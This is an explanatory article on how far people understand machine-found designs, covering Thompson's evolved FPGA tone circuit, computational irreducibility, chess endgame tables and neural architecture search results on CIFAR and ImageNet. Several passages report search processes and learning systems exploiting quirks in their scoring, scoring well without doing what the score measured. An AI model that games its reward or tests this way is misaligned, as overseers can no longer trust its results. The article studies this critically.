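# How far people understand architectures and strategies designed by machines

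## What it means to understand a design found by search

In automated search, a program generates candidate designs, scores each one on a task, and builds the next round from the better ones. Engineers and researchers have used it to produce electronic circuits, game strategies, algorithms and neural network architectures, and some of the results outperform the best human work. Often nobody can say why the winning design works. There are several different gaps in knowledge here, and a small circuit from 1996 helps to distinguish them.

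### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) reports an experiment he ran at the University of Sussex on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose components and wiring a computer can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each of the hundred cells in that corner passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond.

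Thompson left the design to an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that specified what each cell computed and where its inputs came from. The algorithm started with fifty random strings, none of which could do the task at all. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. It then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining high scorers and flipping a few bits at random. By about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared from the output, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as his result. The run lasted two to three weeks and took up none of his own time.

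Thompson then tried to find out which parts mattered. Only about half the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program went through the cells at random, clamped each one to a constant 0 or 1, and kept every clamp that left performance intact. This left 32 cells that could not be clamped without hurting performance, and a few of them had no wired path to the output. Clamping most of these few had a small effect, such as an occasional unwanted pulse. Clamping one of them wrecked the circuit's performance, although the value that cell computed went to none of its neighbours. Thompson suspected that these cells affected the output through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

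Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later studied the circuit with methods closer to neuroscience than to ordinary engineering. They probed internal signals, measured the power consumption, simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined its ancestors from the evolutionary run. They found that while the input is high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stays there. Yet the output is correct for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, so something physical must register how long the pulse lasted while every gate is idle. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version reproduced the effect. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges, but could not confirm it.

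The researchers did explain most of the rest. Feedback loops in one part of the circuit start up differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and the other parts turn that difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of these signals, so clamping them disturbs delicately balanced delays. These cells had looked the most mysterious in 1996, but the researchers could explain them and still couldn't explain the basic timing mechanism.

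The original circuit may remain unexplained. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) recounts that the manufacturer discontinued that family of chips, and that the industry stopped publishing the configuration format such experiments need. After hobbyists and researchers reverse-engineered a newer chip, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a tone discriminator evolved on it. This confirms that the method works on other hardware, but it cannot settle what happened inside the original chip.

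### What, why and where

The word "understanding" runs together three things that a person may know about a design.

One thing a person can know about a design is **what it will do**, meaning which output follows from a given input. They can find out by running the design on that input, or by having run it on many similar ones. Thompson learned this about his circuit almost at once, with a voltmeter and no theory. At its usual working temperature, the circuit gave a steady high output for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output for those below 1.6 kHz.

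Another kind of understanding is knowing **why the design works**, which means being able to explain its mechanism in a way that a person can follow and could reuse in a different design. The explanation for the tone circuit is still incomplete.

Finally, understanding a design includes knowing **where it will fail**, meaning the conditions under which it stops working well. Thompson knew some of these conditions for his circuit. It worked across the range of about 10°C to which it had been exposed during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone began to flicker. The output for the lower tone flickered on a cool evening with the laboratory windows open. Loading the design onto a different corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Thompson found each of these limits by testing for it, a method that can't reveal limits nobody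 thinks to test.

Knowing why a design works helps people predict how it will behave in conditions they have not tested. An evolved circuit could in principle behave well for a long time and then turn erratic, and no short test would catch it. When Thompson and Layzell dissected the tone circuit, they explained only part of how it works, but that part was enough for them to judge such a failure highly unlikely, because each high half of the input wave returns all the gates to the same fixed state, which prevents slow drift.

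### Networks and strategies

Most machine-made designs of current interest are neural networks, or strategies that networks carry out. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, combines the results and passes on the combined value.

A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they are connected. People usually choose the architecture, but a program can also search for one, a process called neural architecture search. The weights are the numbers by which the network's units multiply their inputs. They hold most of what the network has learned from its data, and a large network has billions of them.

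Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. A program compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. In reinforcement learning, the program has only a reward instead of correct answers, and it adjusts the weights to favor behavior that earned more reward.

A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can encounter, such as a move for every position in chess.

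In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Choices that win become more likely, and the opposition keeps getting harder because the copies improve too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who describes this as stacking small discoveries on top of each other millions of times.

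In tree search, a program looks ahead before choosing a move. It tries its possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, and scores the positions it reaches. The full tree in chess or Go is far too large to search, so a program follows only the promising branches, often using a neural network to identify them.

A neural network's architecture can fit on a page, and a person can know it completely while knowing almost nothing about the strategy its weights encode. *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes this point by describing neural networks as grown more than designed.

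### Why search outruns analysis

Designs found by search are hard to understand partly because there are too many alternatives to compare. Thompson's 1,800-bit strings allow 2^1800 different circuits, a number with 542 digits, and his run tested at most 250,000 of them. He could show that the winner was good, but nobody could survey the alternatives to find out whether a simpler circuit, or one that people could read, would have done as well. The weights of a modern neural network allow far more combinations.

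Thompson's formula scored circuits only on their output voltages, so a tidy circuit had no advantage over a tangled one. The formula did not specify which tone should give the high output, and late in the run the best circuit switched which tone did, without lowering its score. A search leaves to chance whatever its score omits, and scores nearly always omit legibility. Thompson's also omitted heat tolerance, so the resulting circuit was fragile as well as puzzling.

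Human engineers avoid such puzzles by the way they work. Thompson describes how they usually break a system into parts that a person can understand on their own, restrict how the parts may interact, and repeat the process at the next level up. These restrictions exist to help the designer. The evolutionary algorithm did not use them, and many parts of the circuit it produced work only in combination. Ablation, the most natural method of analysis, therefore fails, because it involves changing one part and seeing what happens. When Thompson's program clamped certain cells in the top-left corner one at a time, the damage from each was too small for the measurements to detect, but clamping all of them did obvious damage. An analyst who relied on the single tests would have dismissed all of these cells as irrelevant.

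A search also need not stay within human concepts. Engineers treat the cells of an FPGA as logic gates by convention, but physically the cells are small groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Midway through the run, Thompson saw waveforms that would have looked absurd to any digital designer. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo shocked Go players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which broke the conventions they had learned as children. The units inside neural networks also routinely don't match human concepts. Hyperdimensional mentions a very small language model in which researchers at OpenAI found a single unit for "Canada". But larger networks have to represent far more concepts than they have units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

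The tone circuit is not the only evolved design that people have struggled to understand. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jon Bird and Layzell later evolved a set of oscillators and had trouble working out how even the well-behaved ones functioned. But the same article reports a NASA engineer's observation that evolutionary algorithms have several times arrived at designs that human inventors had already patented. Search sometimes finds familiar ideas, perhaps because they are good ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies an assumption behind research into the inner workings of networks, which it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This is the conjecture that when a network learns an algorithm that works on new cases, people can understand that algorithm. Nobody has proved it, and the four reasons above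 do not refute it, because they explain only why a search need not produce a legible design.

### The argument from computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram makes a stronger claim. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome, even for someone who knows all its rules. Finding its state after a million steps takes a million steps or an equal amount of work. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once by a fixed rule. The rule determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some generate patterns so intricate that nobody has found a faster way to predict them than to run them.

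Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), applies this to trained systems. He built simplified relatives of neural networks, trained them by making single random changes, and plotted their internal behavior. The plots looked complicated even for very simple tasks. He concludes that training picks out an existing, probably irreducible process that "happens to work", rather than constructing a mechanism step by step. He compares this to building a wall from stones that are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. Requiring systems to be understandable would then rule out irreducible processes and, he thinks, most of the successes of machine learning.

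Wolfram expects the processes in his models to be irreducible because they look like others that seem to be, but he does not prove it. Even if he is right, it follows only that nobody can predict every detail without running the system. A shorter description of the system could still be true.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested exactly this step. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, took Wolfram's 256 rules and looked for summaries. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and asked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. If A is the original rule, B the rule for blocks and C the summary, the requirement is

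$$C(A^{Tt}(x)) = B^{t}(C(x))$$

for every starting row x. Running the full system for T·t steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and running the block rule for t steps. The summary throws away detail, but what it keeps, it predicts exactly.

They found such summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But if you group its cells in threes and write 1 for a block only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, stretches of 1s shrink from the edges until they vanish, which a person can predict without running anything.

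The result has limits. Rule 146 looks irreducible, but nobody has proved that it is. Rule 110 is the only one in the set with a proof, and the predictable summary that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial: it tracks a pattern that the rule never generates, so it is zero from the first step on. For sixteen rules they found no summary and could not tell whether a longer search would have helped. An irreducible system may or may not, then, have a useful summary. Physics offers the most encouraging case. An office contains some 10^25 air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of any one of them becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature and pressure of the room are still manageable. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain "pockets of computational reducibility" and doubts only whether the pockets in machine learning will coincide with what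 people care about. That has to be tested case by case. In Thompson's circuit they did coincide, at least for its basic behaviour. The description "high above 4.5 kHz, low below 1.6 kHz" is a good summary of transistor dynamics that nobody could calculate.

Shrisha Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the system it explains must disagree with that system on some input. The paper measures the complexity of a system f by K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes it, and treats an explanation as a function g with K(g) < K(f). If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is a contradiction. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler and still accurate if they only have to hold in a limited region of inputs.

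This is a different obstacle from Wolfram's. Rule 110 has a very short description, only eight bits, but there is no general shortcut for predicting its behaviour. A long list of unrelated facts can't be compressed, even though each fact is easy to look up. A design found by search may have either problem or both. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than Wolfram or Rao and argues that the valuable part of a large language model is the same as the unexplainable part. It still grants that partial, local explanations have scientific and safety value.

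These results matter most for predicting failures. Rao's theorem guarantees that a simple explanation is wrong for some inputs, but it doesn't show which ones. Those inputs may never come up, or one of them may cause an accident. A simple explanation can therefore be excellent for predicting ordinary behaviour, and even for teaching, but still be a poor guide to the exceptions.

### The objection from medicine

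People have always used things they could not explain, so perhaps none of this is new. That is an objection to the argument Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*. Humans have so far developed technology largely by understanding mechanisms. Developers now produce AI systems by repeatedly modifying random ones towards desired behaviour, so they do not understand the mechanisms that result. Such systems are more likely to have unwanted effects, which could be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. The paper lists drug development as a counterexample to the premise about past technology, because much of it seems to proceed by trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms.

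Drugs show that people can rely on something without knowing why it works, provided they have other evidence of what it does and where it does harm. Clinical trials supply that evidence, but under favourable conditions. The patients in a trial resemble those who will later take the drug, and most harm appears one person at a time, which leaves a chance to withdraw the drug.

Thompson proposed something similar for circuits. He wanted to score each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that worked across the whole range would survive. He did not promise that this would succeed, because no set of chips covers every condition. Even nominally identical chips do differ. When Whitley and colleagues loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four such modern chips, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz.

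The comparison with medicine breaks down because a drug trial tests a molecule that chemists have already chosen, while a search uses test scores to choose the design and can exploit any quirk in the scoring. Thompson ran into this problem early on. Small frequency effects in his measuring equipment slightly raised the scores of circuits that merely wired the input to the output, and the search got stuck on those useless designs until he recalibrated the formula. Dharna and colleagues collect 26 accounts of surprising results from across machine learning, many of them cases in which a system scored well without doing what the score was meant to measure. A high score on the test that selected a design is thus weak evidence about anything the test left out, and people who want to know where the design will fail need tests that weren't used to select it.

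## Chess endgame tables, where every move is known and few are explained

The endgame is the stage of a chess game when few pieces remain. For a given set of pieces, an endgame table (or "tablebase") lists every possible position and its result under perfect play, usually with a measure of how far away the win is. The program that builds the table works out every position instead of sampling some, so a player who follows the table never makes a mistake. Endgame tables can therefore be used to study how much of a strategy people understand when they can see all of it and know that it is correct.

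### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works back. In a small example, king and rook against king, the program first lists every arrangement of the three pieces, once with White (who has the rook) to move and once with Black to move. Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing when there are no pawns, so the program needs only 10 squares for the lone king. At most 60 squares remain for the white king and 62 for the rook, so there are at most 37,200 arrangements.

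The program then marks every position in which Black is checkmated. In one of them the black king stands in the corner on a8, the white king on b6 and the rook on c8. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) From there the program goes back one move at a time:

1. The rook may have come from c1. With the rook on c1 and White to move, White wins in one move.
2. Before that, the black king may have come from b8. Black would avoid the corner if possible, so the program checks every legal move from b8. The white king covers a7, b7 and c7, and the rook on c1 covers c8. Only a8 is left, so Black is lost on b8 too.
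3. The rook may have reached c1 from c2. With the rook on c2 and White to move, White wins in two moves.

White needs only one good move, but Black is lost only if every move loses. If D(p) is the number of single moves from position p to checkmate, and q stands for any position that one legal move can reach, the whole method is

$$D(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if Black is checkmated}\\ 1+\min_q D(q) & \text{if White is to move}\\ 1+\max_q D(q) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

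where draws, including stalemates, count as infinite. The program repeats the backward steps until it finds nothing new to mark. In this ending the longest win takes 16 moves. Every position still unmarked is a draw, for instance because Black can capture the rook.

Larger tables depend on smaller ones, because a capture leads to an ending with one fewer piece. A separate program can check each entry against the entries one move later, without anyone needing to understand the strategy. If a position is listed as a win in two, White must have a move after which Black cannot avoid mate on the next move.

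### The size of the tables and the longest wins

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred. In 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a set of tables for all seven-piece endings, covering 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, the work took five months on two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory.

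Eight pieces allow about 38,000 trillion positions, and Lichess' *Op1* describes full tables for them as "not on the horizon". Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, and Niklas Fiekas released a partial table in 2025. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way on the same column. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved, so the program could solve this subset without the rest. The partial table takes up 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes). It contains 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games.

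In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position that White wins in 262 moves against the best defence. In 2012 a team at Moscow State University found a seven-piece win of 549 moves. Many people then expected an eight-piece win of more than 1,000 moves, but ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the longest Bourzutschky had found was 584. He searched the endings without pawns, and he counted moves up to the first capture or promotion that keeps the win, or to mate if that comes sooner. By that count, the seven-piece record is 517 moves.

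Most of these wins could never happen in a tournament, because a player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988, the international chess federation extended the limit to 75 moves for several endings, after tables showed wins that needed more than 50. It withdrew the exceptions in 1992.

Strong players have found the long wins baffling. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's wins and concluded that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. He compared the experience to receiving the meaning of life, "but it's in Estonian". Frederic Friedel calls the play of endgame programs "completely incomprehensible" in ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)*. The trainer Mark Dvoretsky suspected that positions built on complex computer analysis but lacking sharp ideas would interest only "certain aesthetes".

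### Masters against a perfect defender

People had trouble with much smaller tables. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one with about four million entries for king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, he built it to settle a dispute with the chess master David Levy about whether such tables were feasible. The side with the queen wins from nearly every position, in at most 35 moves, and masters playing that side could normally expect to beat any human defender.

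*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes an account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, of a demonstration at a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to demonstrate the win against the table's defence and failed despite many attempts. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but could not get them from the program or its author. The table held the right move for every position but no general ideas such as "drive the king to the edge".

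Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, took up the same challenge in 1978 against Thompson's chess machine Belle. He conceded the first game as a draw under the fifty-move rule. According to *Mark Rubery Chess*, he came to the rematch better prepared and won the rook on move 50. Rubery explains that the ending had looked easy because most human defenders don't know how to make the win as difficult as possible.

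Browne's win shows that a strong player can learn to beat a perfect defender without an explanation from the program, though two games by one grandmaster are little evidence of how reliably players can do so. People can also describe the winning technique. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, points to the last 16 moves, in which Browne repeatedly used zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be safe if they did not have to move. One defensive set-up that gives the stronger side particular trouble also has a name, "third-rank defence", which Rubery quotes from the grandmaster John Nunn.

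Nunn went much further, analysing more than twenty endings from Thompson's tables in three books and turning some of them into theories for human players. One was two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling had proposed a defensive position that they thought would hold the draw, but the table showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take up to 66 moves to reach a capture or mate. Michie, the computer scientist Ivan Bratko and the endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft also studied this ending to see what people could learn from its table. Nunn expected writers to go on explaining endings "in more human friendly terms". In all this work, people supplied the concepts and used the tables to check them.

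### Michie's human window

Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, calls Thompson's table the ultimate in "hammer and tongs" methods. He wanted programs that people could follow, and he identified two ways a correct program can fail at this.

A person could easily play from a printed table, looking up each move as in a telephone directory, but the entries include no reasons and there are far too many to memorise. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line to the end is easy to read and see is correct, but nobody could do the search in their head. Other programs fall between these extremes, storing some knowledge and doing some calculation. Michie's "human window" is the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out, which must be neither too large to memorise nor too slow to compute by hand. He thought researchers should find out whether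 such a window exists for each task.

Programmers can make endgame play easier to understand by starting from either a table or pure search. With a table, a learning program can group the positions that call for the same move and look for features they share, replacing thousands of entries with one rule. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan's program ID3 built decision trees, or branching series of questions, for rook against knight. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) compares such trees with search and look-up. With pure search, a chess expert can split an ending into stages and set a goal for each, so that the program needs to look only a few moves ahead. Michie wrote a programming language for such advice, and Bratko wrote similar endgame programs.

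Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs in this middle range are also the cheapest to run, because each extreme wastes either memory or computing time. If so, cost alone would push designers towards concepts. But their argument depends on a market that sells arbitrarily weak computers. They acknowledge that even the cheapest real computer can now hold the queen-against-rook table. Making that program readable therefore no longer saves money.

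Michie also made teaching a criterion for machine learning. Under the weakest version of his criterion, a program has learned if its performance improves with more data. A stronger version also requires the program to state what it has learned in symbols that people can read. The strongest requires it to teach a person, who must then do better than someone who studied the same data without help. Researchers can use this last requirement to measure readability. After experiments with people on two simple games, researchers have since concluded that a machine-learned theory helps people only if it is short and simple to carry out. DeepMind later tried to teach grandmasters concepts taken from its chess program AlphaZero.

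### Chess rules written to be read

Other researchers have tried to make programs produce readable chess advice directly. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) represent a tactic as a rule in formal logic that gives a move to play when a position has certain features. A rule for the fork, for example, applies when a move would let one piece attack the enemy king and another enemy piece at once.

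The rules come from PAL, a 1992 program that used inductive logic programming. In this method, a program receives background facts, examples of a concept and counterexamples, then looks for a rule that covers all the examples and none of the counterexamples. PAL also generated new examples for a person to label, which steered it towards familiar ideas such as the fork and the pin. Human guidance therefore did much to make its rules readable.

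Krishnan and Martens tested seven such tactics on 325,830 positions from online games, measuring how much worse the suggested moves were than an engine's own choice. Measured against the strong engine Stockfish 14, all seven tactics did worse than random moves, scoring between 339 and 748 compared with 328 for random play (lower is better). Measured against Maia, an engine trained to play like a human beginner, five of the seven did better than random. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play.

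The comparison with random play is rough. The score adds up the errors of up to three suggested moves, while the baseline seems to use only one random move, and each tactic's average covers only the positions where that tactic applies. The discovered-check tactic almost never applied. Still, the results give no evidence that the rules capture what makes Stockfish strong.

In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) had a program learn rules from 1,297 moves that beginners had played online. On 100 further positions, the rules imitated the beginners better than random play did, as measured by Stockfish. This is a modest result, and the rules describe beginners' play rather than good play. The researchers also generated short programs that steer an agent around a small grid world. These matched or beat an earlier method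 on five of six tasks, after trying at most 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried hundreds or thousands.

Neither paper tested its rules on human readers. Krishnan and Martens propose adding the tactics to Maia, as a stand-in for a person, and checking whether it wins more games. Krishnan and colleagues suggest judging readability by measures such as the size of a rule, and leave testing whether the strategies improve anyone's play to future work. The rules are readable in form, but nobody has shown that they teach anything, so it is still unknown whether they meet Michie's strongest criterion.

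### Strategies without a proof

The table contained every move of the defence in Toronto, and all of them were correct, but two masters could not find the idea behind them. People can therefore have full access to a strategy without having an explanation of it. A shorter description doesn't necessarily help either. The rules of chess and the backward procedure fit on a few pages and determine the whole table, much as eight bits determine all the patterns of rule 110.

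This also applies to neural networks, where access gives people even less. A table shows which move follows in each position, while someone who reads a network's weights has to run the network to find out. But a table is an extreme case because it stores every position separately. Van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of around 10^50 legal positions in full chess, far too many for any network to store one by one. A network that plays well must rely on regularities, and people may be able to learn some of them, so the difficulty of explaining tables does not show that networks are equally hard to explain.

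A table's lack of explanations matters little in practice. Since 2014 the International Correspondence Chess Federation has let players claim a win or a draw based on a six-piece table, and in 2020 it extended this to seven pieces. Players don't have to understand the winning moves, or even play them. But a table's results are proven only for the rules its programmers encoded. Tables leave out castling, and some also ignore the fifty-move rule, so they may list a win where a tournament player would get only a draw.

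People need reasons much more when a machine's strategy has no proof. A grandmaster who thinks that a table's move loses is wrong, but if the move comes from an unproven strategy, either the grandmaster or the strategy could be wrong, and the grandmaster has to judge which. Van Emden and Vellino describe a similar case that worried Michie. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill, where the rollers had to run at precisely matched speeds to avoid very costly stoppages. The results were disappointing, so the company kept human operators to watch the computer and override it if it seemed about to malfunction. The operators could not understand what it was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when it went wrong.

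## Image-recognition networks found by search, compared with human designs

An endgame table's moves can be proved correct, but nobody can prove that a neural network's architecture is good. Researchers judge an architecture by training a network with it and counting its mistakes on examples they held back from training. They have done this most thoroughly in image recognition, where since 2016 they have tested human designs and designs found by search on the same photographs.

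Researchers test these networks mainly on two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Nearly all the networks are convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and at each position computes one number from the patch under it. A layer applies many filters, and a network stacks many layers. ResNet, a human design from 2015, also has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers unchanged and make very deep networks easier to train.

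### Space, method and evaluation

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search into the search space, the search method and the evaluation.

The search space is the set of designs the program can select from. People define it in advance and usually keep it narrow. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019) describes an early space whose designers excluded networks they already knew to be poor or to need too much computation.

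The search method determines which designs the program tries. Random search tries designs at random and keeps the best. Evolution alters and recombines good designs, as in Thompson's circuit experiment. In reinforcement learning, a second network proposes designs and receives a reward when they perform well.

Evaluation gives each candidate a score. The most reliable way to do this is to train every candidate fully. Li and Talwalkar note that the first searches did so and needed thousands of GPU-days. (A GPU-day is one day of running a GPU, the type of chip on which people usually train networks.) Later programs stopped training early, or trained one large network that contained every candidate, so that all candidates shared its weights. These shortcuts need ten to a thousand times less computation, but the scores can be very inaccurate. Sinha and Chen (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search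 using Progressive Evolution*, ranked all the designs in a small space by shared-weight scores and by their accuracy after separate training. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### A space small enough to search completely

Dong and Yang (2020) built that small space in *NAS-Bench-201*. They fixed most of the network by hand and varied only a building block called the cell. Every network starts with one convolution, followed by fifteen copies of the cell in three groups of five. Between the groups, fixed layers halve the picture's width and height and double the number of filters. A final layer classifies the picture.

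The cell has four points, numbered 0 to 3. Data enters at point 0 and leaves at point 3, and a connection runs from each point to every later one, which makes six: 0→1, 0→2, 0→3, 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3. Each connection carries one of five operations. It can pass on nothing, copy its input unchanged, apply a 1×1 convolution, apply a 3×3 convolution, or average each 3×3 patch. Every point adds up whatever reaches it. The number of possible cells is therefore

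$$5\times5\times5\times5\times5\times5=5^6=15{,}625$$

One of them uses the basic idea of ResNet. It has 3×3 convolutions on connections 0→1 and 1→3, a plain copy on 0→3, and nothing on the other three connections. The output is the original input plus a twice-filtered version of it.

Some of the 15,625 codes describe the same network, as *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) illustrates. If 0→1 is a plain copy, points 0 and 1 hold the same data, so a convolution on 0→2 has the same effect as one on 1→2. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) lists the space as having only about 6,000 architectures.

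Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 designs on CIFAR-10 and on two harder collections: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes. Anyone can now look up a design's score instead of training it. Dong and Yang then ran several search methods 500 times each, using only CIFAR-10, and looked up the chosen designs' scores on all three. The figures are percentages of test pictures that the networks classified correctly.

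| Design | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (human) | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Random search, average | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| Reinforcement learning, average | 93.85 | 71.71 | 45.24 |
| Evolution, average | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| Best in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the human-designed ResNet beats the average result of every search method, and Dong and Yang found that no other network with the same number of weights does better. On two harder image collections, ResNet does worse than even random search, and the best design beats ResNet by 2.65 and 3.68 points. Evolutionary search finds better designs than random search, but on CIFAR-10 the difference (0.22 points) is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

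This lookup table gives a result for every design but no reason for it, as an endgame table does for positions. Its entries are much weaker than an endgame table's because they are measurements rather than proofs and hold for only one training recipe. Dong and Yang acknowledge that using the same recipe throughout may have put some designs at a disadvantage.

### From whole networks to repeated cells

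The searches that started the field chose from far more possible designs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a network called the controller to write out each design as a string of choices. For each layer, the controller chose the filter height, filter width and number of filters from four options each, and selected which earlier layers to connect to. Ignoring connections, fifteen such layers allow 64^15 designs, or about 10^27.

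A program then built the network and trained it for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). The reward R was the cube of the network's best accuracy on separate validation pictures over the last five epochs. If a_1 to a_T are the controller's choices for one design, the program adjusted the controller's weights θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t\mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

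where m is the number of designs in a batch and b is a running average of earlier scores. When a design beats that average, R_k − b is positive and the choices that produced it become more likely. When a design falls short, they become less likely.

The controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 GPUs training 800 networks at a time. The final network misclassified 3.65% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. DenseNet, a leading human design, misclassified 3.74% in one version and 3.46% in another, both with fewer weights than the searched network. Zoph and Le themselves chose where two of the layers would shrink the picture, and after the search they added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

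Zoph and Le examined a simpler 15-layer design from the same project by changing its connections. Its error was 5.50%, which rose to 7.97% without skip connections and 5.56% with every possible skip connection. The controller had produced a design that benefited from skip connections, which human designers already knew were helpful. They also noticed that the design had many rectangular filters and used larger filters in its upper layers, but these observations don't explain why it worked.

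In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) reduced the computation the search needed by repeating the same motifs throughout the network, as human designers often do. They fixed the overall layout and searched for only two cells, one that keeps the picture's size and one that halves it. Each cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two earlier outputs, an operation for each, and a way to combine the results. It chooses from 13 operations, which the team selected because they were the most common in published human designs. There are still about 2 × 10^18 ways to specify a single cell.

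The search used CIFAR-10 and ran for four days on 500 GPUs, a total of 2,000 GPU-days. The earlier method took 22,400. The team then stacked more copies of the best cells to build networks for ImageNet and trained their weights from scratch. They called the result NASNet and its best version NASNet-A.

Its successors mostly kept the repeated cells and changed the search method. AmoebaNet was found by an evolutionary search. ENAS used a controller but shared weights among all candidates. DARTS gave each connection a weighted blend of all the operations, adjusted the blend while training the network's weights, and then kept the strongest operations.

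### Searched and human designs at similar size

The table compares NASNet-A with human designs of roughly the same size, using figures from Zoph and colleagues. Compute is the number of multiply-and-add steps needed to classify one picture. The CIFAR-10 figures are error rates, so lower is better, while higher is better for ImageNet.

| Test | Human design | Weights and compute | Result | NASNet-A weights and compute | Result |
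|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Shake-Shake | 2.9M | 3.55% error | 3.3M | 3.41% error |
| CIFAR-10, large | Shake-Shake | 26.2M | 2.86% error | 27.6M | 2.97% error |
| CIFAR-10, large, with cutout | Shake-Shake | 26.2M | 2.56% error | 27.6M | 2.40% error |
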